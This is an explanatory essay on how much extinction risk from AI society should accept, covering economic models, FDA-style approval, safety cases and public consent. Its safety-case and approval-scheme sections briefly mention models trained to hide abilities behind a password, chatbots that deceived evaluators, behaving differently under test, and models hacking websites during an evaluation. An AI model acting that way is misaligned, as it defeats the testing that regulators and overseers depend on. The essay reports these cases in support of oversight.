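Suppose society uses the AI for T years. Consumption per person rises from c to c × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−dT). Jones finds the T that maximizes expected utility, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the new level of consumption. Measured as a share of consumption, using the AI for slightly longer brings a gain of g and an expected loss of d × v, where v is the value of life. Society should therefore continue while g is greater than d × v, and stop when v has risen to g/d.

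The value of life rises because richer people have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on the form of utility. With logarithmic utility, every 10% increase in consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether a person is rich or poor. The value of life then rises from v to v + gT after T years. Setting this equal to g/d and solving for T gives the best time to stop:

T = 1/d − v/g

With an extinction risk of 1% a year and growth of 10%, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or about two thirds. The best policy is thus to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones reports the same figures. Measuring T in years is a simplification, though, because all the growth and danger in this model arrive at once, so T actually measures how intensively society uses the AI.

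The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the risk is 2% a year, the formula gives a negative number, so society should never start. The answer changes at a risk of g/v, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

The formula also implies, oddly, that society should accept more total risk as the yearly risk falls, because total risk depends on d × T, which equals 1 − dv/g. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the best choice is to use the technology for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total chance of extinction approaches 63%. The result follows from logarithmic utility, under which more growth is always worth having. After 140 years, consumption would be more than a million times higher.

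Few economists think people value wealth that way. A common alternative uses a risk-aversion coefficient, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when extra consumption loses its value faster. At 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. The best period of use then falls from 40 years to 4.5, and the accepted risk from 33% to 4%.

Jones then considers that AI could also lengthen lives. In his second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

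| Risk aversion | First model: years of use at 1% risk a year | First model: total risk accepted | Second model: highest risk for 10% growth | Second model: highest risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic; 1.01 in the second model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only about 7%, but halving the death rate would justify a risk of 29%. Longer life directly offsets the risk of death, whereas extra wealth quickly loses its value. To justify a substantial extinction risk, a developer would therefore need strong evidence of medical benefits, and forecasts of economic growth would help much less.

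In Jones's model, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, future people live longer too, and the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify stricter cutoffs.

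### Learning before wide use

Jones assumes that society knows the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study what society should do when it can learn the risk only over time. They conclude that it should usually adopt a risky technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

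An example with invented numbers shows the value of learning. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 a year for ten years and a 10% chance of causing permanent damage worth 500 instead. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 90 − 50, or 40. Now suppose society first uses it in a tenth of the economy for one year, which reveals whether it is harmful. If it is safe, society gets 1 in the trial year and 90 over the next nine years. If it is harmful, the damage is 50. The trial nearly doubles the expected value, to about 77.

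Companies will tend to move faster than is best for society because they don't bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

The argument for gradual adoption is strongest when a small trial can reveal the danger while doing little damage, as with biased hiring software or unreliable medical advice. The argument is weaker for an AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to cause a catastrophe, or for one whose first serious failure spreads everywhere.

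### Bostrom's case for launching

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a much bolder conclusion by counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies, x, is below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

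This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the cutoff would be 33%. Under this calculation, a gamble on a longer life is also worthwhile whenever it improves the average outcome. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. More elaborate versions of the model allow for this by giving later years less weight.

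Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. A rearrangement of his formula shows that, in the basic version, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, m₁ is the rate of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and society should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, the safety gained by waiting longer no longer outweighs the deaths that would occur in the meantime. The wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50% and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If research halved the risk each year, society should wait until it fell to about 3%.

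Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

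In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's framework could account for such fears, but it excludes everyone not yet born. That omission matters a great deal when the harm is extinction, so a public authority with duties to future generations could not adopt the 97% figure as its standard.

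### Who gains and who bears the risk

A patient who takes natalizumab both gets the benefit and faces the risk, but a laboratory accident or an uncontrolled AI system could kill people who had nothing to gain from the project. Jones and Bostrom largely avoid this problem by assuming that everyone shares in the wealth or the longer life.

Even with equal shares, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. In Jones's first model, a person should want the AI to run only if the yearly risk is below g/v. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and growth of 10%, the cutoff is about 1.7% for someone with average American consumption, 4% for someone who consumes half as much, and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. Bostrom similarly finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch.

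Unequal shares of the gains can reverse this. If a poor person's income would grow by only 1% a year because most of the gains went to others, that person's cutoff would fall from 4% to 0.4%. An authority that looked only at average growth could approve a system whose risks outweighed its benefits for most of the people exposed to it. It would also need evidence on how the benefits would be distributed. Even a fair distribution would not settle whether a majority may accept the risk for everyone else.

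### Benefits that can wait

Jones compares adopting AI with never having it. However, a regulator that refuses an application usually leaves the developer free to apply again, so the benefits may arrive late but are not lost. Jones did not calculate this case, but his second model can be extended to a society that waits ten years and then adopts the AI with no remaining risk. If the risk-aversion coefficient is 2 and AI halves the death rate, the highest risk worth taking today falls from 29% to about 6%. If AI brings only faster growth, the highest risk worth taking falls from 4.9% to about 1.6%.

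Ten years may not be enough to make AI safe, and people who die while waiting never get the benefit. A delay is also worth less if safety research stalls. But these figures show that to justify a launch, a developer must establish that launching now is better than launching later, not just better than never launching. The authority should set a date to reconsider any temporary refusal, because one that nobody revisits becomes permanent.

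### When rivals would deploy anyway

A developer may argue that its system adds little risk because competitors would soon release something just as dangerous. This marginal-risk argument can be correct. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, refusing to approve another one may not protect anyone.

The 2013 pathogen rules relied on similar reasoning when they allowed scientists to create only viruses that could arise in nature. But AI companies respond to each other, whereas evolution does not speed up in response to a laboratory's project. A release that its developer defends as inevitable may therefore push a rival to hurry.

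How much a refusal achieves also depends on the type of harm. If two chatbots would give a terrorist the same help, blocking one may make little difference. Blocking one system does more to prevent loss of control, because each system could fail separately. Five systems with independent 1% chances of causing a catastrophe have a combined risk of about 4.9%. Blocking one reduces this to about 3.9%, a drop of nearly one percentage point, whatever the other four developers do.

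If a rival would soon offer an equally dangerous system, that system would probably bring many of the same medical advances and productivity gains. A developer that counts only the risk it adds beyond its rivals' must count benefits the same way, and the added benefit may be only a few months of earlier access.

A company can control only its own releases, but a public authority can apply the same rule to every developer in its jurisdiction. It has no reason to treat a domestic competitor's future launch as inevitable, because it could refuse that launch too. Foreign developers and models with published weights are harder to stop, so an authority should take the argument that someone else will release a similar system more seriously when it rests on them. Even then, the applicant should have to point to a comparable system that is already available and cannot be withdrawn, because it is too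 easy to predict that somebody will build one.

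## The burden of proof and the cost of wrong decisions

An authority that compares benefits with risks often cannot tell which is larger. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. When the evidence is thin, a developer can deploy an AI system if the government has to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe.

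### American drug law before and after 1962

The United States has tried both arrangements for medicines, and one in between. Under a 1906 law, officials could inspect drugs and remove them from sale only once they were on the market (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). In 1937 a company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador's proposal for an AI model approval system.

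Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The drug could go on sale unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days, a deadline the agency could extend to 180 days. This left the FDA with the burden of finding a fault in the company's evidence before the deadline. The agency could not demand proof that a drug worked, and it barely supervised trials on people.

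Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, exposed these gaps. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she considered the tests inadequate. But 1,200 American doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and they had no legal duty to tell patients about the drug's experimental status. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports ten deformed babies born to women who took these tablets.

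The 1962 amendments removed the deadline. No new drug could go on sale until the FDA had found it safe and effective, using evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials to the agency. Paperwork grew as a result. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

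### The break-even rule

A regulator can approve a harmful product or refuse a good one. People notice the first error because it has identifiable victims. Patients who die because regulators delayed a drug rarely know that it could have saved them, and critics of the FDA call these deaths an "invisible graveyard". The amount of evidence an authority should demand depends on how much damage each error does.

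Let p be the probability that an AI system will cause serious harm, B the benefit if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does. Refusing the system brings neither. Approving it has an expected value of

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive only if

p < B / (B + L)

If the possible loss equals the benefit, the authority should approve any system that is more likely than not to be safe. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, it should approve a system only if the probability that the system is unsafe is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.10%.

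Suppose that 1% of the systems developers submit are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 systems, the results would be:

| Test result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100 | 89,100 | 0.11% |
| Fail | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |

Passing the test lowers the chance that a system is dangerous by a factor of nine, to 0.11%. This is still just above the break-even point, so the authority should refuse the system.

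Now suppose the government has to prove that a system is more likely than not to be dangerous. Even a system that fails the test has only an 8.3% chance of causing serious harm, so the government cannot block it. All 1,000 dangerous systems go into use. With the same test and odds, changing the rule changes the outcome from refusing every system to allowing all of them.

The result for systems that pass is so close that small changes in the assumptions would reverse it. If the test caught 92% of dangerous systems, or if only 0.8% of systems were dangerous to begin with, the authority should approve those that passed. Nobody knows the true share of dangerous frontier AI systems that precisely. A second, independent test of the same quality would lower the remaining risk to about 0.012%, but the two tests together would wrongly block 19% of safe systems. A model that had learned to fool the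 first test might well fool the second too.

The rule also assumes that refusal is permanent. If refusing a safe system only delays its benefit, and the loss from the delay is a tenth of B, the break-even probability falls to about 0.01%.

### What the 1962 law cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what Americans had lost when the burden of proof shifted to drug companies. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made from a single chemical that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

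Other changes might have caused the fall, so Peltzman built a model using data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. A comparison with Britain provided a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

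Losing new drugs does little harm if they would not have worked. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug would have dropped as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that few of the drugs had been useless. By Seidman's account, he estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year in wasted spending, but cost them $300–400 million through fewer drugs and less information and another $50 million through weaker competition. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

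McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) soon published a comment on the study, and Seidman describes the policy world's response to such evaluations as "exceedingly chilly". The study's weakest step is inferring a drug's effectiveness from its sales. Doctors don't pay for the drugs they prescribe and, as Seidman points out, they learn little from their own patients without large controlled trials. A useless drug could therefore sell steadily for years. The paper also leaves out the law's effects on safety. Peltzman dealt with these separately, but nobody knew how many disasters like thalidomide the law had prevented.

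The fall in the number of new drugs is better established than the claim that patients were worse off. Even the evidence on new drugs is limited, because Peltzman had only 15 years of data for his model and introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed.

More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits" to health and the economy. This is strong evidence against needless delay but weaker evidence for moving the burden of proof, because the manufacturers still had to test their vaccines on tens of thousands of people first.

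### One standard for every disease

Drug trials are usually designed so that a drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5% chance of looking effective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked whether this standard for approval makes sense for every disease.

An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper, sets out the method. It gives each disease a severity score between 0 and 1, calculated from deaths and disability among people who have it. The score represents the harm per patient of refusing an effective drug. The harm of approving an ineffective drug is 0.07 for every disease, derived from the average harm of medical treatment. The calculation assumes that a new drug has a 50% chance of working, and finds the trial size and approval standard that minimise the total expected harm.

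Isakov and colleagues found that the best limit on false approvals is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual limit, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

The break-even rule explains the difference. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so wrongly refusing a drug does about ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one. The FDA should therefore approve the drug unless the chance that it is useless exceeds about 91%. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, so the cutoff is about 42%.

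The study supports setting the standard of evidence according to the harm each error would do. Its figures, however, depend on a single average for the harm done by useless drugs, and a drug with a small chance of causing a disaster would need a much stricter standard. For the same reason, the study does not support lenient approval of frontier AI, where the worst error could hurt far more people than the system was meant to help.

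The FDA has moved slightly in this direction. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials. These methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a treatment works, the kind of number the break-even rule needs. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency had accepted such methods for medical devices since 2010. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach the agency describes still relies on the conventional limit on false approvals.

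### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator can veto it based on the results. Companies then test more than they otherwise would, and they have good reason to behave well because they will soon need approval for another product. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make this work for medicines.

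| Condition | New medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule, which stays the same | A model that developers and customers can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable companies | Sponsors register their drugs and have compliance departments | The main developers are well known, but many other firms build on their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known injuries, such as liver damage, with good statistics | Many possible harms, some of which nobody has imagined |
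| Visible testing | Hospitals, funders and outside scientists take part in trials | Developers do much of the testing themselves and publish it unevenly |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors make it hard to sell a drug secretly | Large training runs leave traces, but a company could hide how it uses a model |
| A manageable industry | A limited number of firms, with support from the medical professions | High costs limit the number of developers, but cheaper methods could change that |

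Drug developers are easy to identify partly because the law makes them register, and a law could make AI developers register too. It could also require them to keep records and admit inspectors. These requirements would not be enough without follow-up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they owed.

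The lack of a fixed product is a harder problem. Thousands of patients who take the same pill provide evidence about one product, but reports about an AI model may concern different versions with different tools attached. An unapproved drug can also sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, whereas thieves could steal an unapproved model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring permission before a large training run.

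Carpenter and Ezell see testing as perhaps the most serious obstacle. In red teaming, the most common approach, testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, but they mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that American regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

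Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they expect AI regulators to learn from lighter rules first. But drug regulators learned largely from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach fails if society cannot recover from the first one.

### Salvador's five stages

*Certified Safe* addresses many of these difficulties by starting oversight earlier. Salvador based the process mainly on that of the FAA, which works with a manufacturer from the first design of an aircraft. An imaginary federal agency would oversee any model that needed more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the developer could not move from one stage to the next without the agency's agreement.

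1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computation it intends to use, and discusses the design with the agency.
2. **Permission to train.** It applies with full details of the model, a timetable, security arrangements and a forecast of what the model will be able to do at various points in training.
3. **Training.** The agency compares the model with the forecast and can pause training if the model is far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each.
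4. **Proof.** The developer runs the tests and argues that the model meets every requirement. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of tests, which it may keep secret in advance. If it approves, it issues a document stating exactly how the developer may deploy the model.
5. **Monitoring.** The developer reports incidents and retests the model as new techniques appear. The agency inspects, and can suspend or revoke its approval.

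The developer has to make the case throughout, and the agency checks it. If the model cannot meet a requirement, the developer can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it in a more limited way.

Salvador graded 12 challenges to the scheme and rated five "deep", meaning that the scheme could not succeed without much more work. One of these is unapproved deployment, since a company could secretly copy a newly trained model and let its own engineers use it, or get one model approved and deploy another. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and researchers have shown that a developer could similarly train a model to hide its abilities until somebody enters a password. An employee exposed Volkswagen, so Salvador wants strong protection for whistleblowers.

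The aviation model has also failed. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt its 737 MAX from one requirement, and it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems on the aircraft. Even when the law clearly places the burden of proof on a company, regulators who depend on the company's evidence need the means to check it.

### Safety cases and the limits of testing

To meet that burden, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Test results alone are not enough. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and submarines. They often draw them as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

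For example, a developer might claim that the public cannot use its model to make a biological weapon. It could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its filters reliably block the relevant answers. A regulator can then challenge each argument by asking whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the knowledge, or whether the filters work in every language.

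Affirmative safety is the principle that a developer must provide evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit. The absence of known problems is not enough. A safety case is one way to apply this principle, but a company can write one voluntarily, even if no regulator can reject it.

*Certified Safe* describes a proposal to assign a probability to each claim in the tree and combine them. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true, and each is 99.7% certain, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is false, which is 30 times the break-even probability in the earlier example. Overlapping safeguards can help because the argument may still hold if a claim is false, but only if the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

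Current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear demonstration is enough. They can also compare models, find weaknesses in safeguards and measure how often a known fault occurs under test conditions. Showing that a fault is rare takes far more work. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

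No number of trials is enough if the model behaves differently when tested. *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which chatbots deliberately deceived their evaluators. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, but in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question whether this would reveal much about large models. Tests can also go wrong without anyone noticing, as when Anthropic's models hacked real websites during an evaluation.

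Tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety. If the government carries the burden of proof, it can stop some systems that fail badly, but if developers carry it, many systems that might be safe will have to wait or accept a narrower deployment.

### The objections of 2026

When the White House considered FDA-style review of AI models in the spring of 2026, opponents argued that delays can kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. By some estimates, delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The article adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, notes that reviews of new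 aircraft take five to nine years.

However, most of the 10 to 15 years it takes to bring a drug to market is spent on research and trials. The FDA's final review takes 6 to 10 months, according to *Certified Safe*. Under the paper's scheme for AI, the safety requirements would be agreed while the model was still in training, which would save time. Some delay would remain, but the break-even reasoning can show when it is worth accepting. Suppose that, with the test from the earlier example, every safe system loses a quarter of its benefit to the review, and a safe system that fails loses all of it. Reviewing systems is then better than releasing them all if a dangerous system would do more than about 36 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The objection is therefore convincing for most software, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

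Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that weak early regulation can also hold a technology back, as when governments imposed excessively strict rules on nuclear power after accidents such as Chernobyl.

Opponents also say that approval would entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. Peltzman's estimate of the cost of weaker competition partly supports this. The best reply is to regulate only the most expensive models, whose developers can already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Salvador considered the burden on small firms a minor problem for this reason, but warned that the computing threshold used to identify these models would become outdated. A model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 with one fortieth as many parameters. Keeping the threshold low enough to cover such models would eventually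 bring in smaller firms, while raising it would exempt dangerous models. The agency would have to revise the threshold regularly and help small applicants with the cost.

Castro argues that American companies would bear these costs while foreign rivals carried on. One country's rules cannot stop a model published elsewhere. But strict rules don't always drive an industry to laxer countries. Europe long had weaker drug approval than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell note that it moved towards the American system rather than the reverse.

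The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can define "safe". Without a clear definition, officials could delay a model for any reason, and Castro fears that approvals would follow "shifting political judgments". But the FDA never used an absolute definition either. Its commissioner told Congress in 1964 that insulin could not have stayed on the market under the dictionary meaning of safety. The agency judges each drug for a stated use, and an AI law could likewise name the harms it covers, the use it permits and the level of risk it accepts.

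No such list would be complete, and Salvador counts this among the deep problems. An authority can partly make up for the gaps by approving a limited deployment first and widening it as evidence comes in. That option does not exist for open weights, so a developer that wants to publish them should have to prove more in advance.

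## Public consent to shared risk

However much evidence a developer supplies, some risk will remain, and somebody has to accept it. A patient accepts the risk of an operation by signing a form. Nobody can collect eight billion signatures before launching an AI system, so the case for public control of AI often rests on the idea that a public decision should take their place. The argument has five steps:

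1. Deploying some AI systems exposes everyone to a grave risk.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk must be able to justify it to the people exposed.
3. Individual consent would normally provide the justification, but nobody can obtain it when everyone shares the risk.
4. A legitimate public decision must therefore stand in for individual consent.
5. A company's own decision to deploy does not count as a public decision.

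If all five are right, no company may deploy such a system until the public, or someone entitled to act for it, has agreed.

The argument for public consent applies only to systems that could put everyone at risk. A biased hiring tool can seriously harm job applicants, but it doesn't put everyone at risk. A developer may deny that its model carries any catastrophic risk. If the developer gets to settle that dispute, it can avoid the need for public consent by publishing a low risk estimate.

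### Which risks need justifying

People impose small risks on others when they drive, light a stove or go out with a cold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how a theory of strong individual rights should treat such risks. Breaking a stranger's arm violates the stranger's rights, but it is unclear whether an act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking it does too. Nozick saw no principled way to pick the probability at which a risk becomes a violation, and forbidding every risky act would leave people free to do almost nothing.

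One alternative is to allow risky acts as long as anyone who gets hurt receives full compensation. Nozick objected that people would still live in fear of the injury. He concluded that society may forbid especially dangerous acts but must sometimes compensate the people it stops. For example, it may bar someone with epilepsy from driving, but it must make up for the disadvantage because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. It owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on other people.

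Compensation cannot justify a risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. On Nozick's reasoning, a public authority therefore has good grounds to forbid an AI system that carries a serious risk of extinction. The authority probably would not owe the developer compensation for the ban, because few companies build frontier models and Nozick meant his compensation principle to exclude manufacturers with unusually dangerous processes.

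In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, which a fair exchange can override. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all have the same freedom to drive and are better off than they would be without cars. Hansson considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". He does not think a large total benefit is enough, because society could then put all the danger on a few people.

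Frontier AI currently meets this test poorly. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day gets something in return for the risk, but a farmer with no internet connection faces the same chance of extinction, imposes no comparable risk on others, and may get nothing. Developers could improve the exchange by sharing the gains widely.

But Hansson's test concerns fairness, and a system of risk-taking could be fair even if nobody had voted for it. The argument for public consent therefore has to explain why owing people a justification means needing their agreement. This is easier to explain when people disagree about what a fair exchange would be. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, for example, rich and poor people should accept very different levels of risk. No formula can determine whose level should apply to everyone, so society needs a procedure that the losers can also regard as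 fair.

### Chances and outcomes

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. T. M. Scanlon developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so a million headaches cannot outweigh one death.

The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford showed in 2003 why aircraft are a problem for contractualism. If planes fly over houses for long enough, one will eventually crash and kill somebody on the ground. That person loses their life, while any one passenger would lose only a convenient journey if flying stopped. A contractualist who compares these losses seems committed to grounding every plane.

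Many contractualists therefore compare people's chances before anyone knows who will be harmed. Goldstein and colleagues estimated in 1992 that an American's lifetime chance of being killed on the ground by a crashing plane was about 4 in a million. A risk that small gives each person only a very small complaint against air travel, and most of the people exposed also benefit from it.

But comparing chances can permit too much. Suppose a disease threatens a million people, and a government picks one of them by lottery for a fatal experiment that will produce a cure. The lottery improves everyone's chance of survival, but it still seems monstrous. Johann Frick, who defends comparing chances in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), replies that a policy must be justifiable at every stage. Once the lottery has picked a victim, nobody could justify the killing to that person.

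The defence of aircraft does not apply to a system with a 1% chance of causing extinction. That chance is more than 2,000 times the lifetime risk from falling planes, and everyone bears it. The defence also relies on the survivors' gains making up for the deaths of an unlucky few, but extinction would leave no survivors.

Suppose the same AI system has a 50% chance of finding a cure in time to save a patient with a fatal disease. An authority that refuses the system takes that chance away from the patient, while one that approves it exposes everyone else to a 1% chance of death. A contractualist who compares individual chances and never adds them up should side with the patient, even though approval would kill 80 million people on average. Comparing outcomes instead of chances doesn't help, because the patient and each victim of extinction would both lose their lives. Few people would accept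 this conclusion, so a contractualist who wants to judge AI has to give some weight to the number of people at risk.

A patient who has to wait for the system still has a real grievance, because they never agreed to wait. An authority could reduce that grievance by letting medical researchers use the system first, under tight controls. Patients may accept extra danger for themselves, as they do with experimental drugs, but they cannot accept it on everyone else's behalf.

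### Why individual consent fails

In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson argued that the medical idea of consent does not work for collective decisions. A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation. If everyone affected by a new power station had the same right, one person could stop it for the whole region. It is also hard to say exactly who is affected. Hansson thought people should help shape such decisions, not just accept or reject a finished proposal.

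A company cannot treat people's use of AI as consent to its shared risks, because people who cancel a chatbot subscription still face those risks. David Hume made a similar argument about governments in 1748. He wrote that saying people consent to a government by staying in the country is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

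### Outvoted, foreign and future people

A vote is a poor substitute for consent, because people who vote no must live with the result. In most political disputes they can accept losing because they may win a later vote and reverse the decision. Extinction can't be reversed, so a bare majority is a weak basis for approving a system that might cause it. A country could require a larger majority, or set a limit on imposed risk that no majority may exceed. Either rule makes refusal more likely, which harms anyone who needs the benefits soon. That harm is easier to justify when the possible loss is permanent and the benefits can be postponed.

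People abroad have even less say. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly everyone exposed to a global catastrophe. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, in principle, everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a vote, which on many questions would mean almost everyone on Earth. No institution can hold such a vote, though governments could agree on shared rules. Leaving foreigners out is a bigger problem when a country approves a deployment than when it refuses one, because refusal may delay a cure they want but does not expose them to a new danger.

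Future generations cannot vote or sign treaties. They are also hard to account for under contractualism, because people who never exist have no complaint against whoever prevented their existence. The duty to justify a risk to the people exposed to it therefore leaves out much of what many people think is bad about extinction. Today's voters would have to act partly as trustees for future generations, but they may be tempted not to. For example, an elderly majority might well accept Bostrom's gamble on a longer life.

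### Can a company decide?

A company may reply that it obeys laws made by elected representatives, and that those laws allow it to deploy. This is a good answer if the legislature has studied the danger and deliberately left the choice to developers, because the public has then decided through its representatives, even if it decided badly. If the legislature never considered the danger, or was too divided to act, its inaction is much weaker evidence of consent.

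Under this argument, the public can give an agency clear instructions and the authority to decide, instead of voting on every model. A company cannot give itself that authority, because the people exposed to the risk did not choose its managers and cannot remove them, and the managers stand to gain from a launch.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agree that the development will be safe and controllable, and until the development also has "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, complained in its announcement, *Prominent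 scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent".

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the first 50,000 or so signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and religious and political figures from the left and right. The total later passed 71,000.

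The Statement goes further than the five-step argument because it would stop development as well as deployment. It also requires both public buy-in and scientific consensus that a system is safe, so neither the public nor scientists could approve a system alone.

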